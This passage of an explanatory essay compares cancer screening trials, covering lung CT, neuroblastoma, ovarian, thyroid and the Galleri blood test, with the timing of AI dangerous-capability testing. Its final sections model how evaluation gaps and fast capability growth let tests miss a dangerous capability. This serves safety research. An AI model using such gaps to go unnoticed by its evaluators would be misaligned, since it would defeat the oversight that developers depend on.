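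By the end, doctors had diagnosed 1,701 lung cancers in the CT group and 1,681 in the X-ray group. If screening had worked by removing precursors, the CT group would have had fewer cancers, as the groups invited to endoscopy did. CT did find some tumours that had not yet become invasive, which pathologists at the time grouped with certain slow-growing cancers as bronchioloalveolar carcinoma, but removing them made no visible difference to the total.

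### Measuring growth

Researchers in the NELSON trial in the Netherlands and Belgium used software to measure a nodule's volume on the scan, rather than its diameter. In doubtful cases, they measured it again a few months later to see whether it had grown.

Volume reveals growth that diameter can hide. If a round nodule grows from 100 to 130 cubic millimetres, its volume rises by 30%, but its diameter goes from only 5.8 to 6.3 mm, which a radiologist could easily miss. Two measurements also give an estimate of how long the nodule takes to double in volume:

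doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 ÷ ln (second volume ÷ first volume)

If the two scans were 90 days apart, this nodule's doubling time would be about 240 days.

In the first round, a solid nodule under 50 cubic millimetres (about 4.6 mm across) counted as negative, and one over 500 cubic millimetres (about 10 mm across) counted as positive. Anything in between was indeterminate, and the person had a repeat scan after about three months. The result became positive if the nodule had grown by at least a quarter and was doubling in under 400 days. *Lung cancer in the emergency department* explains that people whose indeterminate nodules grew slowly had no biopsy and waited for the next scheduled scan.

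*Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial* (de Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for men. The table shows them alongside those from NLST.

| | NLST | NELSON, men |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with an indeterminate first result | No such category | 9.2% |
| Positive scans | 24.2% | 2.1% |
| Positive scans that were cancer | 3.6% | 43.5% |
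| False positives as a share of all scans | 23.3% | 1.2% |
| Cancers found by screening | 649 | 203 |
| Cancers found after a negative scan | 44 | 44 |

NELSON's rules probably cut the number of people called back by a little more than half compared with NLST. The trials' false-alarm rates, 23.3% in NLST and 1.2% in NELSON, differ by much more because the trials classified results differently. Someone with a harmless 6 mm nodule would probably have had a repeat scan in either trial, but NLST would have recorded a false positive and NELSON an indeterminate result that later became negative. NELSON's indeterminate and positive results together made up at most 11% of scans, which is the fairer figure to compare with NLST's 23.3%. The repeat scan is quick and painless. In NELSON's later rounds, 55% of new nodules had disappeared by the time of the repeat scan.

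NELSON may have missed more cancers in exchange for its lower rate of false alarms. Sensitivity, calculated by the detection method used for the Dutch stool tests, was 82% in NELSON and 94% in NLST. But NELSON's scans were up to two and a half years apart, compared with one year in NLST, so new cancers had more time to appear between scans. Comparing the two trials can't separate the effect of the rules for reading scans from that of the longer gaps.

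### Deaths in NELSON

The NELSON researchers sent questionnaires to 606,409 people aged 50 to 74 and identified 30,959 who had smoked enough to qualify. The minimum was more than 15 cigarettes a day for over 25 years or more than 10 a day for over 30 years, and former smokers had to have quit within the past ten years. About half of those eligible agreed to take part. Most were men, because few women in the region had smoked heavily for that long. The researchers invited half the participants to have scans at the start and after one, three and five and a half years, while the other half had no screening.

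Ten years later, lung cancer had killed 156 of the 6,583 men in the screening group and 206 of the 6,612 in the control group. The death rate was 24% lower with screening (95% confidence interval 6% to 39%), or one death prevented for about every 134 men invited. This is a better result than in NLST, perhaps partly because of more screening rounds and longer follow-up, but the estimate is very imprecise. Among the 2,594 women, the death rate was 33% lower with screening, but the group was small enough that this could be due to chance.

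Screening also found cancers at a much earlier stage. Of the 203 cancers found by scans, 59% were at stage I and 9% at stage IV. Of the cancers in the control group, 13% were at stage I and 46% at stage IV.

Total deaths did not fall, with 868 among men in the screening group and 860 in the control group. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer concluded, in a comment that IQWiG cites, that screening had saved no lives overall, but the trial can't establish that. Preventing 50 lung cancer deaths would have reduced total deaths by about 6%, which is within the confidence interval of an 8% reduction to an 11% increase. A small chance excess of deaths from other causes was enough to hide the benefit.

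A more modest version of Gigerenzer's objection is harder to answer. Heavy smokers also die of heart disease, other lung diseases and other cancers, so some of those whom screening saves from lung cancer may not live much longer than they would have without it. A count of lung cancer deaths does not measure how many years they gain.

### The smaller European trials

Five other European trials each had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 participants, too few for any one of them to measure an effect on deaths. IQWiG combined them with NELSON and found 19% fewer lung cancer deaths with screening (95% confidence interval 9% to 28%). Within about ten years, 23 of every 1,000 people invited to screening died of lung cancer, compared with 28 of every 1,000 not invited. When IQWiG kept only the three trials with the most reliable methods, the estimated reduction was 20% but no longer statistically significant.

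Another analysis, *Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT in Smokers*, puts the reduction at 20% in trials that compared CT with no screening, but only 12% when it includes the American trials that used X-rays. It attributes the lower figure to using NLST data from the twelve-year follow-up, by which time later deaths had diluted the effect. This fits the NLST results, in which the number of deaths prevented stayed the same while the percentage reduction fell.

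### Counting harmless cancers

No scan or biopsy can identify an overdiagnosed lung cancer with certainty, so researchers estimate how many there are by comparing a screened group with a control group. They divide the number of extra cancers in the screened group by the number detected by screening. In the first NLST report, the CT group had 1,060 cancers and the X-ray group had 941. The difference of 119, divided by the 649 cancers detected by CT screening, gives an estimated overdiagnosis rate of 18%.

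That figure was too high because it included cancers that would have caused symptoms later. Over the following years, doctors diagnosed many similar cancers in the X-ray group, and the difference between the groups shrank to 20 cancers, or 3%. The difference in NELSON also shrank, within a single year.

| Trial | Years since last screening round | Extra cancers as a share of those found by screening |
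|---|---|---|
| NLST, first report | 4.5 | 18% |
| NLST, extended follow-up | 9.3 | 3% |
| NELSON, men, first estimate | 4.5 | 20% |
| NELSON, men, a year later | 5.5 | 9% |
| Danish trial | 5 | 67% |
| ITALUNG (Italy) | 4.5 | 0% |

De Koning and colleagues cite models in which CT can find some cancers 9 to 12 years before they would cause symptoms, which suggests that NELSON's 9% estimate of overdiagnosis was still too high. The estimate's confidence interval is very wide, from well below zero to 32%.

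Denmark's trial estimated overdiagnosis at 67% and Italy's at zero. Follow-up time can't explain the difference, since both trials had followed people for about five years after the last scan. Chance explains part of it, because *Screening for lung cancer*, a review of these estimates, reports a range from −4% to 67%, and a true rate of overdiagnosis can't be negative. But chance doesn't easily account for the whole Danish result, for which the trial's researchers gave a confidence interval of 37% to 95%.

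IQWiG suggests that newer scanners and software that measures volume may have found more cancers of every kind, including harmless ones. The Danish trial used both, whereas ITALUNG relied mostly on older scanners. But NELSON also used both, and its estimate was far lower. Much of the Danish excess might have disappeared with longer follow-up, as happened in the two large trials.

NLST's 3% estimate of overdiagnosis may be too low, because it combines two differences that partly cancel out. The CT group had 75 more bronchioloalveolar carcinomas than the X-ray group but 55 fewer cancers of other types. If the 55 were due to chance, overdiagnosis was closer to 12%. But CT may have caught some tumours in this mild form, while similar tumours in the X-ray group grew into other types before doctors found them. In that case, 3% is about right. Comparing CT with X-rays also misses any harmless cancers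 that both tests detect.

The longest follow-up seems to best support an overdiagnosis rate between 3% and 12%, but that range applies to heavy smokers. In Taiwan, where CT screening spread among women who mostly had never smoked, diagnoses of early-stage lung cancer rose more than sixfold with no fall in late-stage cancer, according to *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*.

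Overdiagnosis does more harm in lung screening than in cervical or bowel screening, because treatment usually means removing part of a lung. IQWiG estimated that inviting 1,000 heavy smokers to screening prevents about 5 deaths from lung cancer in ten years. It also estimated that between 1 and 15 of the 1,000 have an invasive procedure for something benign, and between 0 and 22 are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. IQWiG judged that the benefit outweighs the harm, though the balance looks much closer at the upper end of those ranges.

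### Screening outside trials

The first US recommendation, from the Preventive Services Task Force, largely followed NLST's entry rules. It advised annual scans for people aged 55 to 80 with at least 30 pack-years who still smoked or had quit within 15 years. The task force revised its advice after NELSON and further modelling, as *Lung Cancer Screening in Asbestos-Exposed Populations* recounts, and since 2021 has recommended starting at 50 with at least 20 pack-years. In July 2025 Australia began offering a scan every two years to people aged 50 to 70 who have smoked at least 30 pack-years and either still smoke or quit within the past ten years.

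Hospitals that adopt screening may do more harm than the trial centres did if more of their patients die after surgery. In NLST, about 1% of patients died after surgery to remove a lung tumour, compared with 4% across the United States at the time. About 670 positive CT scans in the trial led to surgery. At the national death rate, roughly 20 more of those patients would have died, which would have offset part of the CT group's reduction of 87 lung cancer deaths relative to the X-ray group. This estimate uses a national death rate that is more than a decade old.

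It also depends on how radiologists read the scans. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* reports that the false-positive rate at NLST's centres ranged from 3.8% to 69%, though all of them used the same definition of a positive scan. Rules based on growth should help, but only if doctors and patients are willing to leave a possible cancer in place for three months until a second scan.

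Few eligible people attended at first. *Design of the first national lung cancer screening program*, a paper on Croatia's programme, cites early uptake of about 4% in the United States and attributes the low figure to anxiety about biopsies and surgery. Later surveys found higher uptake, but still only among a minority of eligible people. More than 90% of the people in NLST and most of those in NELSON had their scans, but they were volunteers. At 4% uptake, a programme that prevented a fifth of lung cancer deaths among attenders would prevent only about 1% of lung cancer deaths in the whole eligible population.

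## Screening programmes that failed

Low attendance limits what lung screening can achieve, but a programme can also fail to save lives when most people take part. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, reports that about 90% of Japanese families took part in urine screening of babies for neuroblastoma, a cancer of the nervous system. According to *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*, the Japanese government halted the programme in 2003 because of possible overdiagnosis and a lack of evidence that it reduced deaths. Screening for ovarian cancer, X-ray screening for lung cancer and ultrasound screening for thyroid cancer have also had disappointing results, for different reasons.

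### Neuroblastoma in infants

Neuroblastoma seemed ideal for screening. Most of these tumours release substances that can be measured in urine, and children diagnosed young do much better. *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?* gives a five-year survival of 86% for babies diagnosed at six weeks and 24% for children diagnosed at three years. If the tumours simply became more dangerous as children grew, finding them in infancy would save many lives.

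Katanoda cites encouraging early results from Kyoto, where reported survival among neuroblastoma patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began. But Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, points out that some neuroblastomas disappear on their own, so overdiagnosis could have inflated the later figure.

Two large studies published in 2002 compared death rates. In the first, led by Woods in Quebec, researchers offered urine tests for neuroblastoma at three weeks and six months to children born between 1989 and 1994. *Should We Screen Newborns for Neuroblastoma?* reports participation of 91% for the first test and 76% for the second. Science News' *No benefit from screening* reports that the tests found signs of the cancer about twice as often as expected from records of unscreened children elsewhere in North America. The death rate over the next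 nine years was essentially the same as among the unscreened children.

In the second study, Schilling and colleagues screened about 1.5 million one-year-olds in Germany and compared them with children in states that had no screening. Testing at one year should have been closer to the age when the dangerous tumours appear. Screening found 149 neuroblastomas, and three of those children died. Another 55 children developed the disease after a negative test, and 14 of them died. Stage 4 disease was about as common in the screened group (3.7 cases per 100,000 children) as in the comparison group (3.8), and death rates were similar. Schilling and colleagues estimated that about 7 per 100,000 screened children were overdiagnosed, or roughly two-thirds of those whose tumours the test found.

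Neuroblastoma behaves more like two diseases than two stages of one. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* describes a mild form that appears before the age of one and often regresses. About half of cases develop after 18 months and spread. Babies survived more often largely because they had the mild form, so diagnosing more of them did not help the children who would later develop the form that spreads.

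Doctors had little chance of seeing neuroblastomas regress spontaneously before screening began. *How frequent is spontaneous remission of neuroblastomas?* (Carlsen, 1990) found documented regression in fewer than 2% of Danish cases between 1943 and 1980, though Carlsen thought the true rate might be higher. Tumours that came and went without symptoms would never have entered the records.

Children with correctly diagnosed but harmless tumours could still have surgery or chemotherapy, so false alarms were not the decisive problem either. Cigna's *Neuroblastoma Screening* gives a positive predictive value of 52% for one programme and 8.4% for the German one. A Canadian study reported by HealthDay (2005) estimated that the United States and Canada spared more than 9,200 children unnecessary treatment by not screening between 1989 and 2002.

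### Ovarian cancer

Overdiagnosis can't explain the result of UKCTOCS, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening. Between 2001 and 2005 it recruited about 200,000 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74. A quarter had an annual blood test for CA125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release, followed by an ultrasound scan if the level was rising suspiciously. Another quarter had an annual ultrasound, and half had no screening. Screening ended in 2011, and Menon and colleagues reported the final results in 2021, after a median follow-up of 16 years.

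| | Blood test first | Ultrasound | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50,625 | 50,623 | 101,314 |
| Ovarian and fallopian tube cancers | 522 | 517 | 1,016 |
| Deaths from these cancers | 296 | 291 | 619 |

The blood test led to earlier diagnosis. Stage I and II cancers were 39% more common in that group than without screening, and stage IV cancers were 24.5% less common. Relative to group size, the total number of cancers was almost the same, so most of the extra early cancers must have been ones that would otherwise have been found later. But the death rate was only about 4% lower. A rough calculation from the number of deaths gives a range from 17% lower to 10% higher, so a small benefit is possible, but not the kind that bowel or lung screening achieved.

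Ovarian cancer screening most likely failed because doctors still found the deadliest cancers too late. High-grade serous cancer, which causes most ovarian cancer deaths, often spreads through the abdomen before it causes symptoms. Finding it at stage III instead of stage IV counts as earlier detection, but the cancer usually comes back after treatment at either stage.

In 2016 the researchers reported 15% fewer deaths in the blood-test group, a difference that could have been due to chance. There was some hope that longer follow-up would make the difference clearer, but it shrank. In Norway's sigmoidoscopy trial, by contrast, the difference in deaths emerged only after about a decade, so a promising but uncertain early result can strengthen or fade with time.

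Screening also led to needless operations, because doctors usually have to remove an ovary to find out whether a suspicious growth is cancer. For every 10,000 annual screens, 14 women in the blood-test group and 50 in the ultrasound group had surgery that found no cancer. About 3% of these women had a major complication.

### Lung cancer and chest X-rays

X-rays and CT scans can be compared more directly, because both look for the same disease, and researchers have tried both in heavy smokers.

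The Mayo Lung Project began in 1971 and randomized 9,211 male smokers into two groups. Researchers offered one group a chest X-ray and a test of coughed-up cells every four months for six years, and advised the other to have both tests once a year. By 1983, doctors had diagnosed 206 lung cancers in the first group and 160 in the second, but lung cancer had killed almost the same number of men in each, 122 and 115.

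After a median follow-up of about 20 years, lung cancer had killed 337 men in the screened group and 303 in the control group. Yet among men who had early-stage tumours removed, median survival was 16 years in the screened group and 5 years in the control group. Judged by survival alone, the programme would have looked successful. The screened group also still had more diagnosed cancers, 585 against 500, which suggests that some of them were harmless.

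Many men in the control group followed the advice to have annual tests, so the trial in effect compared frequent screening with less frequent screening. A much larger American trial, PLCO, avoided that problem by comparing annual X-rays with usual care. It randomized 154,901 people aged 55 to 74, including many who had never smoked, and offered the screening group up to four X-rays. Oken and colleagues reported in 2011 that after 13 years there were 1,213 lung cancer deaths in the X-ray group and 1,230 in the control group. Doctors had diagnosed only 5% more lung cancers in the X-ray group, a difference that could be due to chance.

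About 30,000 of the participants would have qualified for NLST, the American CT trial. Among them, lung cancer deaths over six years were 6% lower with X-rays. The confidence interval ran from 19% lower to 10% higher, which doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But in NLST, CT prevented deaths that X-rays did not, so the choice of test mattered.

Chest X-rays in NLST had a sensitivity of 67% by the detection method. That may seem adequate beside the stool tests, but it doesn't account for how large the tumours were. Suppose CT can show a tumour at 5 mm and an X-ray can't reliably show it until 20 mm. If the tumour's volume doubles every 120 days, it takes about two years to grow from 5 mm to 20 mm, and the cancer may spread in that time. These sizes are illustrative, but they show why two tests can find the same cancer and have different effects on whether the patient lives.

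### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea set up a national screening programme for several common cancers in 1999. Thyroid cancer wasn't one of them, but many clinics offered a neck ultrasound as a cheap extra. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that thyroid cancer diagnosis rates had risen fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, with more than 40,000 people diagnosed in 2011 alone. The death rate had stayed flat, at fewer than 400 deaths a year.

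Nearly all the increase was in papillary thyroid cancer, which usually grows very slowly. Post-mortem studies suggest that at least a third of adults have a small one, and hardly any of them die of it. Ultrasound could therefore find many harmless cancers but prevent very few deaths.

Overdiagnosis is a much simpler explanation than a real rise in thyroid cancer with screening preventing the extra deaths. Those two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly for nearly two decades. But no one randomized people to thyroid screening, so other explanations are possible in principle.

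Most patients had surgery. Two-thirds of those operations removed the whole thyroid, which leaves patients taking replacement hormones for life. About 11% of patients were left with too little of the hormone that controls calcium levels, and 2% with a paralysed vocal cord. After a group of Korean doctors campaigned against the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

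### A blood test for many cancers

Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood. The Galleri test, made by the American company GRAIL, detects chemical marks on these fragments that are typical of cancer and predicts which organ the fragments came from. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports the main results of the NHS-Galleri trial. The trial, which GRAIL funded, randomly assigned 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77 to two groups and invited them to give three annual blood samples. The laboratory tested one group's samples and stored the other's.

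The goal was to reduce stage III and IV diagnoses of 12 types of cancer that cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The researchers had projected a fall of about 20%, but 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had such cancers, a rate ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). The table gives the results by stage, counted slightly differently.

| Stage at diagnosis, 12 cancer types | Tested | Control |
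|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 |
| III | 360 | 287 |
| IV | 341 | 394 |

The 14% fall in stage IV cancers is the most favourable result for the test, though its confidence interval runs from a 26% reduction to no effect. Some cancers that would have reached stage IV were probably found at stage III instead. This can't explain all the extra stage III cancers, because there were 73 more at stage III and only 53 fewer at stage IV. The rest could be cancers that were still undiagnosed in the control group, cancers that would never have caused harm, or the result of chance.

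Sasieni and colleagues think the first round may have hidden a benefit by uncovering a backlog of existing cancers. The rate ratio for stage III and IV cancers was 1.19 in the first round, 0.95 in the second and 0.88 in the third. This pattern fits their explanation, but each estimate is also compatible with no effect.

Missed cancers, not false alarms, held the Galleri test back. In *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of only 30.7%, counting cancers diagnosed within a year of each test. About two-thirds of the cancers it missed were at stage I or II. Specificity was 99.55%, and 52% of people with a positive result had cancer, compared with about 8% in the first round of Dutch stool testing.

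Galleri has an advantage over thyroid ultrasound in that it is fairly good at finding dangerous cancers, because aggressive tumours tend to shed more DNA. Its sensitivity for the 12 deadlier types was between 48% and 63%, depending on the round, and much lower for prostate cancer and melanoma, many of which are harmless. But tumours also shed more DNA as they grow, so the test is best at finding dangerous cancers when they are hardest to cure. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* cites an earlier study, of people whose cancer status was already known, in which sensitivity rose from 16.8% at stage I to 90.1% at stage IV.

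It is too early to say that Galleri doesn't save lives. The researchers plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visits, but they did not design the trial to be large enough to settle whether the test reduces them. In UKCTOCS, a bigger fall in stage IV disease led to no clear fall in deaths, which is a reason for caution. In NLST, however, stage IV cancers fell by a third and deaths also fell. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes the editorial published with the results, which gives an unambiguous "no" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening.

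### Successes and failures side by side

| Programme | Precursor or curable stage | Speed | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pap smear | Removable precursor | Usually slow | Women in an age range | Fewer cancers and deaths |
| Guaiac stool test | Mainly early cancer | Usually slow | Adults in an age range | Fewer deaths |
| Sigmoidoscopy | Removable precursor | Usually slow | Adults in an age range | Fewer cancers and deaths |
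| Colonoscopy | Removable precursor | Usually slow | Adults in an age range | Fewer cancers, no clear fall in deaths at 13 years |
| Low-dose CT | Early cancer | Varies, often years | Heavy smokers | Fewer lung cancer deaths |
| Chest X-ray | Early cancer, often found too late | Varies, often years | Male smokers (Mayo), adults aged 55–74 (PLCO) | No clear fall in deaths |
| Neuroblastoma urine test | Curable in infancy, but mostly a mild form | Mild form regresses, dangerous form spreads | All infants | More cancers, no fall in deaths |
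| Ovarian blood test or ultrasound | Early cancer, but seldom the deadliest type | Deadliest type often spreads early | Women aged 50–74 | No clear fall in deaths, despite earlier diagnosis with the blood test |
| Thyroid ultrasound | Curable, but mostly harmless | Very slow | Adults who paid for a scan | Fifteenfold rise in diagnoses, flat death rate |
| Galleri blood test | Early cancer, which the test often misses | Varies by cancer | Adults aged 50–77 | No fall in stage III and IV cancers, deaths not yet known |

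None of the three conditions in the usual explanation separates the successes from the failures. Thyroid cancer is the slowest of these diseases, and screening for it was among the worst failures. The Mayo Lung Project selected people at high risk and still failed, while cervical and bowel programmes succeeded without selecting for risk. Doctors could cure at least some early cases of every disease in the table, although only cervical and bowel screening found a precursor that they could routinely remove.

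Chest X-ray screening is the most informative failure because, for heavy smokers, it differed from CT screening only in the test. The disease, how fast it progressed and the treatment were the same. Most of the other comparisons involve different diseases in different people, so it is harder to say which difference mattered.

The successful programmes found cancers or precursors that would have killed people, while treatment could still change the outcome. This condition almost restates that screening worked, so it is more useful when split into parts that researchers can check separately. A programme can meet one part and still save nobody. Neuroblastoma and thyroid screening mostly found tumours that would not have killed, and ovarian screening found dangerous ones too late.

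This explanation comes from ten programmes, most of them chosen because their results were already known, and another explanation could easily fit so few cases. Galleri offers a fairer way to check the explanation because nobody yet knows its effect on deaths. Its low sensitivity for early cancers suggests that the effect will be small. A large fall in deaths would mean that finding cancers at stage III instead of stage IV matters more than the ovarian trial implies.

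## Slow progression and repeated testing

Slow progression leaves time to test the same person again, although thyroid screening shows that it isn't enough to make a programme worthwhile. A single round of smears in Osmanabad had no clear effect on deaths from cervical cancer, whereas England's programme, which repeated the smear every few years, prevented an estimated 70% of those deaths. AI developers also test repeatedly, though over months rather than decades, and the same arithmetic shows how much they can gain from it.

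### Several chances to find each case

Suppose a test has sensitivity s, and its errors are independent, so that missing a case once makes a second miss no more likely. One test misses a case with probability 1 − s, and n tests all miss it with probability

(1 − s)ⁿ

A test with 50% sensitivity misses half of cases when used once, a quarter when used twice and 12.5% when used three times. At 80% sensitivity, three rounds of testing miss fewer than 1%.

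The number of tests that could find a cancer is roughly its detectable window divided by the interval between tests. If a cancer is detectable for five years and the patient is tested every two years, two or three tests could find it, depending on when it arises. At a sensitivity of 50%, a programme would miss about 19% of such cancers, the average of the miss rates for two tests (25%) and three (12.5%).

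This helps explain how such different estimates could fit the records of the French stool-test programme. With a test every two years, screening would miss 25% of cancers if the window were two years and sensitivity 75%, and 19% if the window were five years and sensitivity 50%.

The average time that cancers are detectable before symptoms can obscure the fast-growing ones, which matter most. If half of cancers are detectable for one year and half for nine, the average is still five years, but testing every two years at 50% sensitivity misses about 40% of cancers, compared with 19% when every cancer is detectable for five years. Half of the fast-growing cancers appear and cause symptoms between two tests, so no test can find them.

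### Misses that repeat

Errors in repeated tests are often not independent. If a bowel tumour doesn't bleed, as may have been true of many of the Dutch interval cancers, another stool test a month later won't find it either.

Suppose a test has an overall sensitivity of 50% but can never detect 30% of cases. It must then find about 71% of the rest. Three runs would miss all of the undetectable cases and about 2% of the others, or 32% of all cases.

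| Number of tests | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 30% of cases are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 30% |

The two columns start at the same figure, so measuring a test's sensitivity once can't show which column applies. After three tests, the programme with cases invisible to the test misses more than twice as many cases as the simple formula predicts, and further tests barely reduce the number missed.

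### How quickly AI capabilities grow

AI testing has a detectable window too. It starts when a test can first show that a developer's models have reached a warning level and ends when they reach a dangerous level. The window's length depends on how far apart the two levels are and how quickly models improve.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their improvement by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs for the task. Suppose the danger level is a horizon of 16 hours and the warning level is 4 hours, two doublings below it. The developer has 14 months between the warning and the danger if the horizon doubles every seven months, but eight if it doubles every four.

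The table gives the doubling times that METR (2026) published in *Time Horizon 1.1*, with the window each would imply.

| Period | Doubling time | Two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 9 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 6 months |

The choice of starting point for the trend can shorten the window by more than half. For the period since 2023, the confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, and the estimate was 165 days before METR changed its set of tasks. METR measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a March 2026 correction to the measurements and describes values above 16 hours as unreliable. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide little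 evidence of how soon a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had revised this to 4.7 months. If a warning came two doublings below the danger level, a developer using the first estimate would have expected 16 months before models reached that level. Using the revised estimate, the developer would have expected about nine months.

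Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that the evidence doesn't show how the pace will change or when models will reach particular thresholds.

OpenAI's safety classifications give an actual interval instead of a projected one. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as having "High" cyber capability, released on 5 February 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the first to reach the next level, "Critical", on 1 September. That is just under seven months, but these are the dates of decisions. The true gap may have been shorter, because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution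 and its models may not have reached that level until later. They may also have reached Critical before September.

Cancers don't progress faster from one year to the next, but AI development may. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a November METR report based on internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in developing AI. If doubling times halved as a result, an eight-month window would shrink to four months. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

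The window could also be longer than these trends suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of real tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, while real work is messy. Real cyberattacks are messy too, so this is a serious objection to using METR's trend to predict when AI will become dangerous. But the comparison covers only four months at one company, and an attacker who can keep trying may not need an 80% success rate.

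### How often developers test

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that developers can't run dangerous-capability evaluations constantly. They usually test when they have a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, followed by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September, GPT-6 Astra. If it fully tested each one, its full tests were seven or eight weeks apart on average.

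The table shows the chance of missing the warning altogether with a test that has a sensitivity of 50% and independent errors.

| Time between tests | 14-month window | 8-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1% | 6% |
| 3 months | 4% | 17% |
| 6 months | 21% | 42% |

The figures that make testing every two months look adequate for either window are optimistic. The developer needs time to respond to a warning, which shortens the useful window. If preparing safeguards takes three months, an eight-month window leaves five months in which a warning is useful, and the chance that two-monthly tests miss the capability in that time rises from 6% to 19%. If the test cannot detect 30% of dangerous capabilities, the chance of missing one is at least 30% however often the developer runs the test.

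A miss in AI testing could also do more harm than one in cancer screening. A bowel screening programme that misses one cancer in eight still helps the seven patients whose cancers it finds. An AI developer has a single series of models, and one missed warning could affect everyone those models can harm.

Outsiders test models less often. METR's list of time horizons omitted models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 because METR can't evaluate every release. Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. For Claude Opus 5.5, testers had access to the model over 10 business days (METR, 2026).

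Testing only when a new model is ready can also miss changes between tests. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview saved at different points in training. The later version completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier one could not.

All of these calculations assume a gap of two doublings between warning and danger, and nobody knows whether such a gap exists for a given capability. If the gap is smaller than expected, a model can pass one scheduled test without showing even the warning signs and already be dangerous by the next, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

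### How far tests lag behind

Tests may detect that AI models have crossed a threshold only after a delay. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this delay mathematically. They place capabilities on a single scale of danger and assign each part of the scale a detection rate, which is high where evaluators have good tests and low where they have few. They estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests never raise a false alarm, so the estimate can only be correct or too low.

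If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that testers still haven't noticed a crossing when systems are d units past the threshold is

exp(−k × d)

where exp is the exponential function. This is the repetition formula in continuous form. Each unit of progress acts like one more independent test with a sensitivity of 1 − exp(−k).

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and progress of one unit per time step. Their results correspond to detection rates of 2 for a strong set of tests and 0.5 for a weak one, or sensitivities of 86% and 39% per unit.

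| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, when testers detect the crossing | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of never detecting it | Close to zero | Just under 10% |
| Chance of never detecting it if testing is thin above level 6 | About 10% | 40% |

The weak tests do surprisingly well when equally good tests exist at every level, because they have five chances to detect the crossing. When the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had time to write harder tests, most of those chances are lost. The drop affects the strong tests less, since they usually detect the crossing within the first unit.

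Detecting a crossing late matters less if the threshold is a warning level set well below the dangerous level. If one unit on the scale is one doubling, and the dangerous level is two units above the warning level, the weak tests would fail to warn in time in 37% of cases and the strong tests in about 2%.

Progress helps in this model only because more capable systems can pass harder tests. Bova and colleagues assume that old results persist, so repeating a test that missed something reveals nothing new. Evaluators therefore gain by adding tests further up the scale, and the researchers recommend splitting the budget between tests close to current abilities and tests for more severe dangers. They also acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. Their percentages are illustrations, not estimates of how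 good today's tests are.

### How many failures show that a capability is absent

A developer needs to know how many failed trials are enough to conclude that a model can't do a task. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats this as a one-sided statistical test. The developer chooses a success rate that would be worrying, then runs independent trials and checks whether so few successes would be unlikely if the model's true rate were that high.

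The repetition formula gives the number of trials that must all fail before a given success rate becomes unlikely. A model that succeeds 1% of the time fails n trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 trials.

| Worrying success rate | Consecutive failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

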